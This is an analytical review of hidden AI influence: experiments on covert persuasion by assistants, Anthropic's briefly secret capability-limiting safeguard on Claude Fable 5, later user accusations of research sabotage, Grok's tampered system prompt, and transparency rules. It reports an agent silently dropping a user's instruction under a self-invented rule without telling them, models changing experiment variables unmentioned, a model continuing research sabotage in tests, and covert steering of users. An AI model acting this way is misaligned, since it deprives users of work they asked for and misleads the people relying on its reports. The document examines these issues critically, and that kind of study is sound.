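An assistant can shift people's opinions without debating them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant configured to suggest text favouring one side. Their posts tended to favour the same side, as did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

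Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Science Advances* in 2026, with more than 2,500 participants and topics including the death penalty and fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants' views moved towards the assistant's position without their noticing. Neither warning them beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards prevented the shift.

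*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen, so they write part of the argument themselves.

Experts can be influenced this way too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave an AI coding agent to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish cause and effect. The practitioners had to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

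The agent also leaned one way on the final recommendation, but the direct effect was smaller and uncertain (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). The four earlier leans together predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 percent figure is fairly imprecise because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people. Even so, the agent had a large influence on their analysis without giving any advice that a reviewer could call wrong.

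### Why the effects are so different

An obvious explanation is that people hold firmer views on politics than on which book to buy. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot argued against it. Few people shopping for a novel already have a strong opinion about the five titles on the screen. The analysts faced choices on which experts can reasonably disagree.

Loosely held beliefs move easily. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models substantially shifted average belief in both directions. Participants who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards, than those who talked to the model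 debunking it. A tilt on an obscure ballot measure might therefore work better than one on a familiar economic policy, though no field experiment seems to have tested this.

But settled views can't be the main reason for Kalla's small effect, because one open conversation moved opinion on the policy by the equivalent of 21 points. The amount of argument probably matters more. A hidden persuader that argues for a policy only when it comes up may get few chances if the user is asking about recipes or spreadsheets. By contrast, the whole conversation in the shopping and advice experiments was about the decision the researchers measured.

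Hiding the aim also makes a model less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to be subtle, persuasion fell by about 20 points, mostly because the models stopped using some of the tactics that worked. A political chatbot that hides its aim faces the same trade-off, since a long run of facts against the user's position is persuasive but conspicuous.

Repeated exposure on a single question can have a stronger effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and each time saw a slightly biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. Judging faces differs greatly from forming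 political views, but someone who consults a tilted assistant on one subject every working day may be closer to this situation than to Kalla's.

The difference between AI's effects on opinions and on purchases may be partly due to timing. A shopper acts on the answer straight away, while a voter may act months later, after hearing from many other people. AI can also influence political behaviour when people can act immediately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies with 14,779 UK adults, in which conversations with a model had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a real petition with one's name and email address.

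### What users notice

Most people do not notice a hidden aim. When Salvi and colleagues asked, 22.3 percent of those who had talked to the persuading model and 14.6 percent of those who had talked to the covert one said they had perceived bias. People who did notice were usually right about what the model was promoting. They named the correct books 80 percent of the time with the persuading model and 68 percent with the covert one.

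Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives, but some participants raised them. For purchases, 13 percent mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the adviser without psychological tactics, and 29 percent did so for the adviser with them. For personal problems, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. The tactics apparently made shoppers more suspicious without reliably making the adviser more persuasive. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision, so satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the problem.

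According to Herdagdelen and colleagues, the analysts who worked with a leaning agent mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points when justifying their choices, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all.

These rates may be higher than they would be with an ordinary product. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, then asked them directly about bias. Someone using an assistant at home gets one answer and has no untilted version to compare it with.

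It is less clear whether a warning would help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who read a general warning before talking to a persuasive model moved about 46 percent less across the pooled studies. A preregistered UK experiment from July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found that disclosing the intent to persuade made persuasion less effective. But warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the chatbot was then less successful at correcting an economic misconception they held.

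Other experiments found no clear benefit from disclosure. The "Sponsored" labels and warning in the bookshop lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

These null results don't rule out warnings being moderately useful. In the bookshop experiment, the standard errors imply a range for the warning's effect from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, before correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Just the Facts*, the undisclosed AI reduced belief by about 11 points, and disclosure could plausibly have changed that effect by anything from a 6-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. A 46 percent cut would be a reduction of about 5 points, which falls inside that range, although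 the data favoured no effect. The researchers provided all of these warnings, which a user of a secretly steered assistant would not get.

### Small effects across a billion users

If an assistant has a billion users and a hidden tilt changes the minds of 1 percent of them, that is ten million people. This is some reason to take tiny effects seriously, because one setting pushes everyone the same way and the individual effects add up. Hidden steering is also cheap. Simon cites an estimate that persuasion by language model costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. A host that tilts answers it already serves has already paid to reach its users.

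Simon and Tadepalli doubt that AI persuasion works at scale, because getting people's attention is harder than winning the argument. Tadepalli finds no sign of it working in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign's texting chatbots got a reply from only 1.7 percent of the voters they targeted, and the party that bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising did worse than its polls. But these messages went to strangers, and Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. An assistant's users have come to it with a question, though given Kalla's result, they may still pay little attention to the topic someone wants to influence.

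Multiplying the estimated 1 point by a billion users assumes that the effect is real, when the true figure could be zero. It also assumes that the users form a single electorate and that all of them could be persuaded. Kalla's chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, whereas if a model had a partisan tilt, many of the people it reached would already agree with it.

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, 40 million of whom use the assistant. If half of those users oppose the side the steering favours, and 1 percent of those opponents switch, that side gains 200,000 votes. Its share rises by 0.2 points and its margin by 0.4, enough to decide only a very close election. This estimate is generous because it assumes that a changed opinion on one policy becomes a changed vote.

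In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half the effect of one conversation faded within a month, but a permanent tilt would keep renewing the effect. Rival assistants, news coverage and campaigns might offset some of it. But if several assistants ran the same model with the same vector, users who switched between them would encounter the same tilt in each.

The argument needs fewer assumptions for commerce, because a seller benefits from every additional sale and doesn't need a majority. A brand that goes from 30 to 31 percent of purchases has sold about 3 percent more, and the measured effects on choice are much larger than 1 percentage point. However, those effects were measured with a free ebook and may not carry over to an expensive product that buyers research elsewhere.

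### From prompts to steering vectors

A reader sees only the text, so two interventions that produce the same answers will have the same effect on them. The results above therefore apply to steering if a vector can produce text like that of the prompted models.

A fixed steering vector probably couldn't promote the sponsored books in the bookshop as the instructed model did, because the software picked one at random from the five results of each search. A fixed vector can't represent a choice that changes with each search. It could only favour something the model already represents, such as a genre or perhaps a famous brand. A model following instructions can also ask what the customer likes, answer an objection and plan over several turns, while a fixed vector adds the same push whatever the customer says.

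Political persuasion poses another difficulty because it depends on facts. In *Just the Facts*, a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was markedly less persuasive than all the others, while one that supplied facts with no instruction to persuade was about as persuasive as the standard version. A vector that only made answers warmer or more confident would probably change few political beliefs. To change more, the vector would have to change which facts the model brings up. Tam's steered completions did bring up different facts, but they included some invented quotations.

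The writing-assistant experiments are a closer match to steering. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant produced one opinion more often than the other without following a plan for the conversation, and a steering vector for political slant does the same. Users' opinions shifted in these experiments too, so a vector may have some effect without reproducing a prompted model's tactics.

Results from prompted models may understate what steering could do in one respect, because a model can refuse a prompt. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracies, it almost entirely refused. Steering can change what a model refuses, so a host that controls the weights might get text that it could not get by prompting.

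No published experiment appears to compare how prompted and steered models influence human readers. A direct test would randomly assign people to an unmodified model, a prompted version of it or a steered version of it, with the last two matched for how strongly their text leans. If those two versions changed choices equally and people noticed them equally often, the existing results on prompted models would apply to steering. If the steered version had less effect, the gap would show how much of the persuasion came from tactics that a fixed vector can't produce.

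## Documented cases of hidden changes to deployed assistants

For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened some of its newest public model's answers without telling the people who received them. It did this to withhold help with building rival AI models, and it named steering vectors among its methods. The best-known case of political slant involved xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025. Someone had edited Grok's system prompt, and steering played no known part.

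### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The same weights also run as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has classifiers that screen its traffic for risky subjects. When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's software visibly passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original system card on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building a pipeline for a model's initial training, setting up training across many machines, or designing specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but that the company would limit its effectiveness without notifying the user. It would do this through methods such as prompt modification,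 steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights.

That list doesn't show which methods Anthropic used. In the revised card, Anthropic describes the initial version only as a runtime modification of the model's capabilities, which could mean any of the three. So Anthropic did secretly change answers as it served them, but no one has publicly confirmed that a steering vector altered any particular user's answer.

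Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but the affected organisations could still have run into the safeguard regularly.

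The backlash began within hours. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), it centred on one paragraph of the 319-page card, and the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. On June 10 the company told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It gave Wired the same apology.

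Anthropic's developer account then announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week". In November, an Anthropic employee said the withdrawal happened on June 10. It is therefore unclear when the last user received a secretly weakened answer, but the hidden version probably lasted days at most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. The interface that operators use to build their own products blocks flagged requests by default and returns a category of refusal. Operators can choose an automatic fallback instead, in which case the response records the fallback. Users of an operator's product therefore learn about the switch only if the operator tells them.

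Anthropic also rewrote the passages that had described the hidden safeguard. A changelog records the change, but the list of methods is gone, and readers can now find the original wording only in old copies or quotations.

### What went wrong in the prototypes

The revised card keeps one account of the hidden version, in section 7.6 on the model's welfare. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company compares this to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in an earlier model, which would repeatedly reason to one answer and then give another.

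Anthropic responded by tracking distress through outward signs in the text and probes of the model's internal activations. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguard than without it. The company also described the safeguard to Claude models in interviews. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model preferred the visible replacement but still had some objections to it.

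The failures are more useful than the interviews for detecting hidden interventions. Experiments on small open models had already shown that strong steering makes text incoherent, and Anthropic had a comparable problem when it modified a frontier model's capabilities at runtime. A crude intervention may therefore leave signs users could notice. But Anthropic fixed the problem before launch, or at least the part that showed up as distress. Section 7.6 does not include a measure of how much the final version weakened answers or whether users could have noticed.

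### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained the decision in a statement from its developer account, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who wants help with a training pipeline can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and each attempt reveals a little more about where the classifier draws the line. To withstand this, the classifier must be broad enough to catch the rewordings, so it will also catch innocent requests. Without a notice, the person can't easily tell which attempts failed, so a narrower classifier is enough. Anthropic said this allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

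This argument is reasonable for classifiers in general but weaker for the companies this one was meant to stop. A company that trains frontier models can run the code it receives, measure its speed and give the same task to a competitor's model. That takes longer than looking for a notice, so secrecy slows probing without preventing it. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in its system card, so these companies knew they should check.

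The claim about false positives also has a problem, because researchers who are flagged by mistake are less likely to complain when the safeguard is hidden. They get a mediocre answer and have no particular reason to write to Anthropic. The company would therefore miss many of the complaints that normally expose a classifier's errors, and its count of false positives would be based mostly on its own testing.

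Still, Anthropic was probably right that visible safeguards have a downside. A spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's current documentation, harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the category for frontier model development. Users whom a visible safeguard wrongly blocks are worse off than if a narrow hidden one had left them alone, but better off than if a hidden one had wrongly caught them, because they know to go elsewhere.

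### The case against

The critics' main objection was that a user cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from a poor one. According to Goldman, they felt Anthropic had broken the expectation that a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. A refusal would waste only one request, but a researcher given a weakened answer might spend days debugging, or abandon a good idea because the experiment built on that answer failed.

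Once Anthropic had said that it might secretly weaken answers about AI development, everyone working near that subject, including the great majority whose answers it never changed, could suspect that it had done so whenever they got a bad answer. In Anthropic's defence, the safeguard covered a tiny share of traffic, and the company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. But that share counts only the answers that Anthropic changed, and the defence assumes that the classifier flagged the right people.

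The system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned model would undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic thinks those developers would be fairly likely to notice, from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable actions", but it rates this as only a weak protection. A safeguard that secretly makes the model worse at AI research could produce the same signs, though Anthropic doesn't draw this connection. A laboratory that noticed these signs would struggle to tell a malfunctioning model from one that was following company policy.

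Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible doesn't address their objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which he argued would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

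The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* accepts that Anthropic has legitimate commercial or safety reasons to stop others from using its models to develop frontier models, but calls the initial approach a serious mistake. This seems the most defensible position. Anthropic's stated worry was that it might speed up developers with weaker safeguards, and a visible refusal withholds the help just as well if the classifier is hard enough to get around.

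### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5.2, limiting the model's progress during training in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on November 9, and Breunig (2026) quotes the passage about these limits in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips). Anthropic said that the training changes had not affected related skills, such as hardware development and traditional machine-learning research, and that it does not alter those skills while serving the model. A few topics still triggered a visible fallback.

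A limit set in training also weakens answers without the user being told, but it affects everyone who uses the model, so the company can't aim it at particular customers.

On November 24, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had written a set of instructions called DoNotSabotage that sent Claude's work to competing models instead. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that many people in a Reddit thread described similar experiences and broadly considered the behaviour anticompetitive.

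According to KIberblick, a developer known as Astropulse compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He then had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow his tools down. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model meant to estimate IQ.

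Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) identifies Edwin Wee Arbus as a member of Anthropic's communications team. Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and told Schirano that it does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time. He blamed some of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card, but acknowledged that the company had used hidden safeguards for the first two days after Fable 5 launched.

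Arbus thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. According to KIberblick, he added that this also happens with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes, and that it isn't specific to machine learning. He asked people with complaints to send their session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate.

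### Why transcripts could not settle it

A transcript records what the assistant wrote and did, but establishing that someone sabotaged the work also requires knowing what the assistant would otherwise have done and why it didn't. The same bad training code could have at least four explanations: a hidden change at serving time, the limit set in training, overcaution, or an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar task.

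Breunig notes that users posted screenshots and anecdotes, but no full traces or repeatable experiments. Astropulse's comparison was more concrete, but two training runs can differ for many reasons besides sabotage, such as an early choice of settings that happened to work badly. His auditor was a rival company's model, and a model asked to look for deliberate slowdowns may describe ordinary bad decisions as deliberate. It would have been fairer to have the auditor review code from several assistants without being told which one wrote it.

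Some users also pointed out that Claude had admitted its mistakes. This is very weak evidence because, as Breunig observes, models will apologise to an angry user even after doing good work.

Breunig's own experience supports an innocent explanation. While he was running some unusual experiments, an offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later would lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without mentioning it. Instructions to hold everything else fixed and test one thing at a time largely solved the problem. He saw similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and even in models with their safety training removed. This kind of failure can therefore happen without a company planning it, but not every complaint necessarily had the same cause.

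Overcaution best explains Kozloski's case. In Pearl's description of the record Kozloski posted, the agent appeared to accept the instruction about race, then removed it under a rule it had set for itself and did not report the removal. The rule appears in the text, so what happened can be explained without a hidden vector. In principle, though, a vector that made a model more cautious could also lead it to write such rules, and the transcript would look the same.

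Anthropic could not prove its side from transcripts either, because a user would see a clean transcript whether or not the company had steered the model. The session identifiers might let Anthropic look up what its servers did, but outsiders would still have to trust its account of the result. KIberblick found no independent investigation as of November 28.

A benchmark is slightly stronger evidence than an anecdote. Breunig cites an AI development benchmark on which Fable 5.2 scored below GLM-5.3, which is consistent with the limit Anthropic announced. But a low score isn't enough to tell whether that limit or a change at serving time was responsible.

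Arbus's denial was only about training, so it did not rule out a model that undermines research without having been trained to. When outside testers started Mythos 5 partway through tasks whose earlier steps were aimed at compromising research, it continued those efforts more often than previous models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had supplied the earlier steps. The test also involved an earlier model, so it does not explain the November complaints.

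On balance, the published evidence favours the innocent explanations. The complaints covered subjects as different as model training and dating, which would be odd if a safeguard against rival AI developers were the cause, and users of other companies' models reported similar failures. Many people nevertheless found sabotage plausible, in large part because of the June episode involving the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. Breunig attributes the lack of trust in Anthropic among people at the cutting edge of AI largely to that safeguard.

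### Grok's altered prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said that someone had modified the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, require further review before employees could change them, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

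The new instruction gave Grok, a deployed assistant with a very large audience, a hidden political slant. It was discovered within hours because it also affected answers on topics unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked like opinions Grok might have picked up in training, and the change might have lasted much longer.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction appeared in the reasoning that Grok displayed before answering. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval.

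People discovered the February instruction because it was text that the model could repeat, whereas a steering vector contains no text. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check them for political content, but it would not reveal a vector added by the serving code.

Grok is therefore a documented case of political tilt without steering. Anthropic listed steering as a method for Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but the safeguard's purpose was to limit what the model could do, and nothing suggests that the company used it to favour a party, a product or a point of view. Nobody has documented a case in which hidden steering gave an assistant a political tilt.

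Anthropic had to identify requests on one subject with a classifier, change only the answers to those requests, and decide not to notify the user. A host that wanted to bias answers about an election would have to do the same, and would also need a steering vector that worked reliably enough on that subject.

The Fable 5 case also shows that the lack of known political or commercial examples is weak evidence that none exist. Critics learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's system card, and there is no sign that anyone had spotted it from the answers. Users had hardly any chance to notice it, because it affected so little traffic over so few days. But a host that wanted to hide such a change would not have disclosed it in a system card.

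## What users are told about how answers are shaped

No major company policy or disclosure law specifically requires companies to tell users about activation steering. Several still cover it because they apply to a result, such as an unlabelled paid recommendation, regardless of the method that produced it. Others cover only text, usually the system prompt, so a company could fully comply with them while steering its model without telling users.

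### What companies publish about their own changes

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps, and xAI promised to do the same for Grok. These publications don't include any steering vectors or the prompts that operators write for their own products.

OpenAI tends to announce the effect of a system prompt change without publishing the new wording. In a January 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI told users that a change to the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality would make its tone more conversational, but didn't reproduce the prompt. This general disclosure would have been just as informative if OpenAI had used a steering vector instead.

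Another entry in the release notes is a closer parallel to steering, because it involves a setting that leaves no text in the conversation. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at its Standard and Light levels. It accidentally reduced the Extended level too, which people choose when they want longer reasoning. OpenAI restored that level on February 4 and explained the history in a note that day. For the 25 days in between, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, and the release notes have no earlier entry about the change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide it.

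### Promises about manipulation and hidden agendas

Both companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it will not allow anyone, in any deployment, to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it also promises "further transparency" when it significantly adapts the model's behaviour, "e.g., via system messages or due to local laws". OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026 and listed no change to these commitments in its revision notes.

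The promise mentions system messages only as an example, so it also covers a significant change made with a steering vector. OpenAI's later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates the promise more narrowly, committing the company to "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" in products like ChatGPT. Read literally, this doesn't cover steering. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to create a loophole, since system messages are the method the Spec describes for adapting a model after training. But it could just as easily have promised never to compromise objectivity by any means.

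The Spec also has a structural gap, because its ranking of instructions doesn't cover steering vectors. The Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, the operator and the user. If a system message tells the model to ignore all safety policies, the model is supposed to refuse, because the fixed rules outrank the message. A steering vector isn't a message, so the model receives no instruction to compare with the rules and reject.

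The rule against pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI has the same problem. In the Spec's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should answer that the free plan may be enough. As an instruction to the model, the rule can't stop an engineer from adding a vector that makes ChatGPT favour paid plans. But OpenAI also describes the rule as a commitment about its own intentions, which are to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment does cover changes to activations, because it concerns what the company is trying to achieve.

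OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants but leaves out most of how the company produces it. The rules therefore don't become obsolete when engineers find a new technique, but someone could read the whole document without learning whether OpenAI uses activation steering.

In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude not to manipulate people, pursue hidden agendas, or give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising someone. One of the constitution's tests for manipulation is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing a person. The test is sensible when a model chooses its own words, but it works only if the model knows about the influence. When an engineer adds a steering vector, the engineer has chosen the influence, and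 the model may not know about it.

### What operators may keep to themselves

Operators have more room for secrecy. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know that an operator's instructions exist, and that operators may not know about system messages that OpenAI inserts. Beyond what its usage policies require, OpenAI only encourages operators to follow the transparency principles it applies to ChatGPT. It reasons that anyone who wants a transparent experience can use ChatGPT directly. This helps only those who already suspect that the shopping assistant they are using is biased.

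The Spec allows operators to slant answers in some ways. In one of its examples, a shop called Acme tells the model not to bring up competitors and to steer customers towards its own products, and the model is right to comply. Few customers would be surprised by that. Operators can also override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps such a shift "transparent and legible", which is true for whoever writes the instruction, but users still can't see it when an operator writes it.

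Anthropic similarly lets operators keep their system prompts confidential. Claude may decline to repeat a confidential prompt, but it shouldn't claim to have none, so a user who asks can at least learn that hidden instructions exist. There is no equivalent safeguard for steering, because a model with an active steering vector and no system prompt could truthfully answer that it has no hidden instructions.

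### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free and Go plans see labeled ads below answers. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that "advertisers have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT’s responses". The company currently accepts no political advertising and keeps ads away from conversations about politics.

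This is the strongest of the company promises on commercial influence because it rules out the result, whatever the method. A steering vector that an advertiser paid for would break it, and so would a paid line in the system prompt. It is less clear whether the promise covers payments that OpenAI doesn't class as advertising, such as a revenue-sharing deal with a shop, although the commitment not to optimise answers for revenue should cover most of those.

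Users can't check the promise by comparing the ads with the answers. OpenAI selects ads partly from the content of the conversation, so an ad for a tent may well appear under an answer that recommends the same tent, even if advertising had no influence on the answer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the question of how users could trust a model that a company had trained or fine-tuned to earn advertising revenue. Keeping the ad server separate from the model doesn't fully resolve this, because a company could still train the model on what brings in money. There is no evidence that OpenAI does so.

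OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced Sponsored Agents in September 2026. In this format, which the company is testing, a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent itself is the advertisement, so one label can cover the whole conversation. It makes little difference to the user whether the sponsor's influence comes from a prompt or a steering vector, because the user already knows that the agent represents the sponsor.

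### European labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains its main transparency duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Other duties cover deepfakes, text published to inform the public, and systems that recognise emotions. For Article 50, the delay the European Commission proposed in November 2025 covered only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market.

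None of these rules requires a company to explain why an assistant gave one answer rather than another. A company whose steered chatbot tells users it is a chatbot has met the first duty. Even the emotion rule wouldn't apply to a host that strengthened a steering vector when a user's messages sounded anxious, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, which doesn't include typed words.

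The marking duty may even lead to more hidden interventions. One way to mark text is to nudge word probabilities as the model writes, in a pattern that a detector can later find. Camargo cites Google's SynthID-Text as proof that a company can do this at scale without reducing the quality of the text. The pattern is pseudorandom and favours no party or product, so it is harmless. But a law requiring a notice for every invisible change to an answer would put a notice on every watermarked reply.

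The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing the problem. Article 26 requires platforms to make clear in real time that each advertisement is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. The definition depends on payment for promoting a message, whatever the method. But the host couldn't tell which answers to label. In the earlier example, an intervention raises brand A from 30 to 36 recommendations in every hundred conversations. About 30 of the 36 would have happened anyway, and the host can't know which six the intervention caused. To comply, it would have to label every answer generated with the intervention on, including those that recommended brand B.

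Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems, which suggest information or determine how prominently it appears. A steering vector that affects which laptop an assistant lists first looks like such a parameter. But this disclosure is general, so a user would learn only that commercial factors can play a part.

Both articles are also limited to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information from their users and disseminate it to the public. An assistant that answers one person in private doesn't clearly fit that definition. Camargo seems right to treat the recommender rules as a model for future law, without arguing that they already cover every change made while a model runs.

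The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025, covers political messages spread by any means, if someone normally pays for them or they form part of a campaign. Each message needs a label naming its sponsor and a notice with further details, including any link to a particular election. A party that paid a host to steer answers about a referendum would have trouble arguing that this was not political advertising, whatever technique the host used. If a host slanted its answers because of its owner's convictions and nobody paid for it, the answers would be harder to classify. What people suspected with Grok is closer to this second case.

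### Endorsements and federal contracts in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides cover recommendations that consumers take to be someone's honest view. The guides call for clear and conspicuous disclosure if the endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight people give the recommendation. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable, so a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. The guides are the Commission's interpretation of consumer law and aren't binding rules in themselves.

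A brand preference that a seller paid for seems to fall within the guides' purpose, because people who ask an assistant about laptops presumably believe that the answer isn't an advertisement. Whether an assistant can be an endorser is less settled, because the guides are about opinions and experiences, and software has neither in the ordinary sense. The guides also fit badly when a company favours its own products. A user who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's subscriptions knows who made ChatGPT, so the connection is unlikely to surprise them, though they may not expect the company to have adjusted the answer.

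US government purchasing rules address political bias most directly. An executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. This wording covers steering because it concerns the outputs and the developer's intention. The exception for judgments the user can readily see also makes disclosure a defence.

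The evidence that vendors have to provide is more limited. The order lets them show compliance through system prompts, specifications, evaluations and similar documents, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Under its memo, agencies should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. They can ask for more, including information about changes a company has made to another developer's model.

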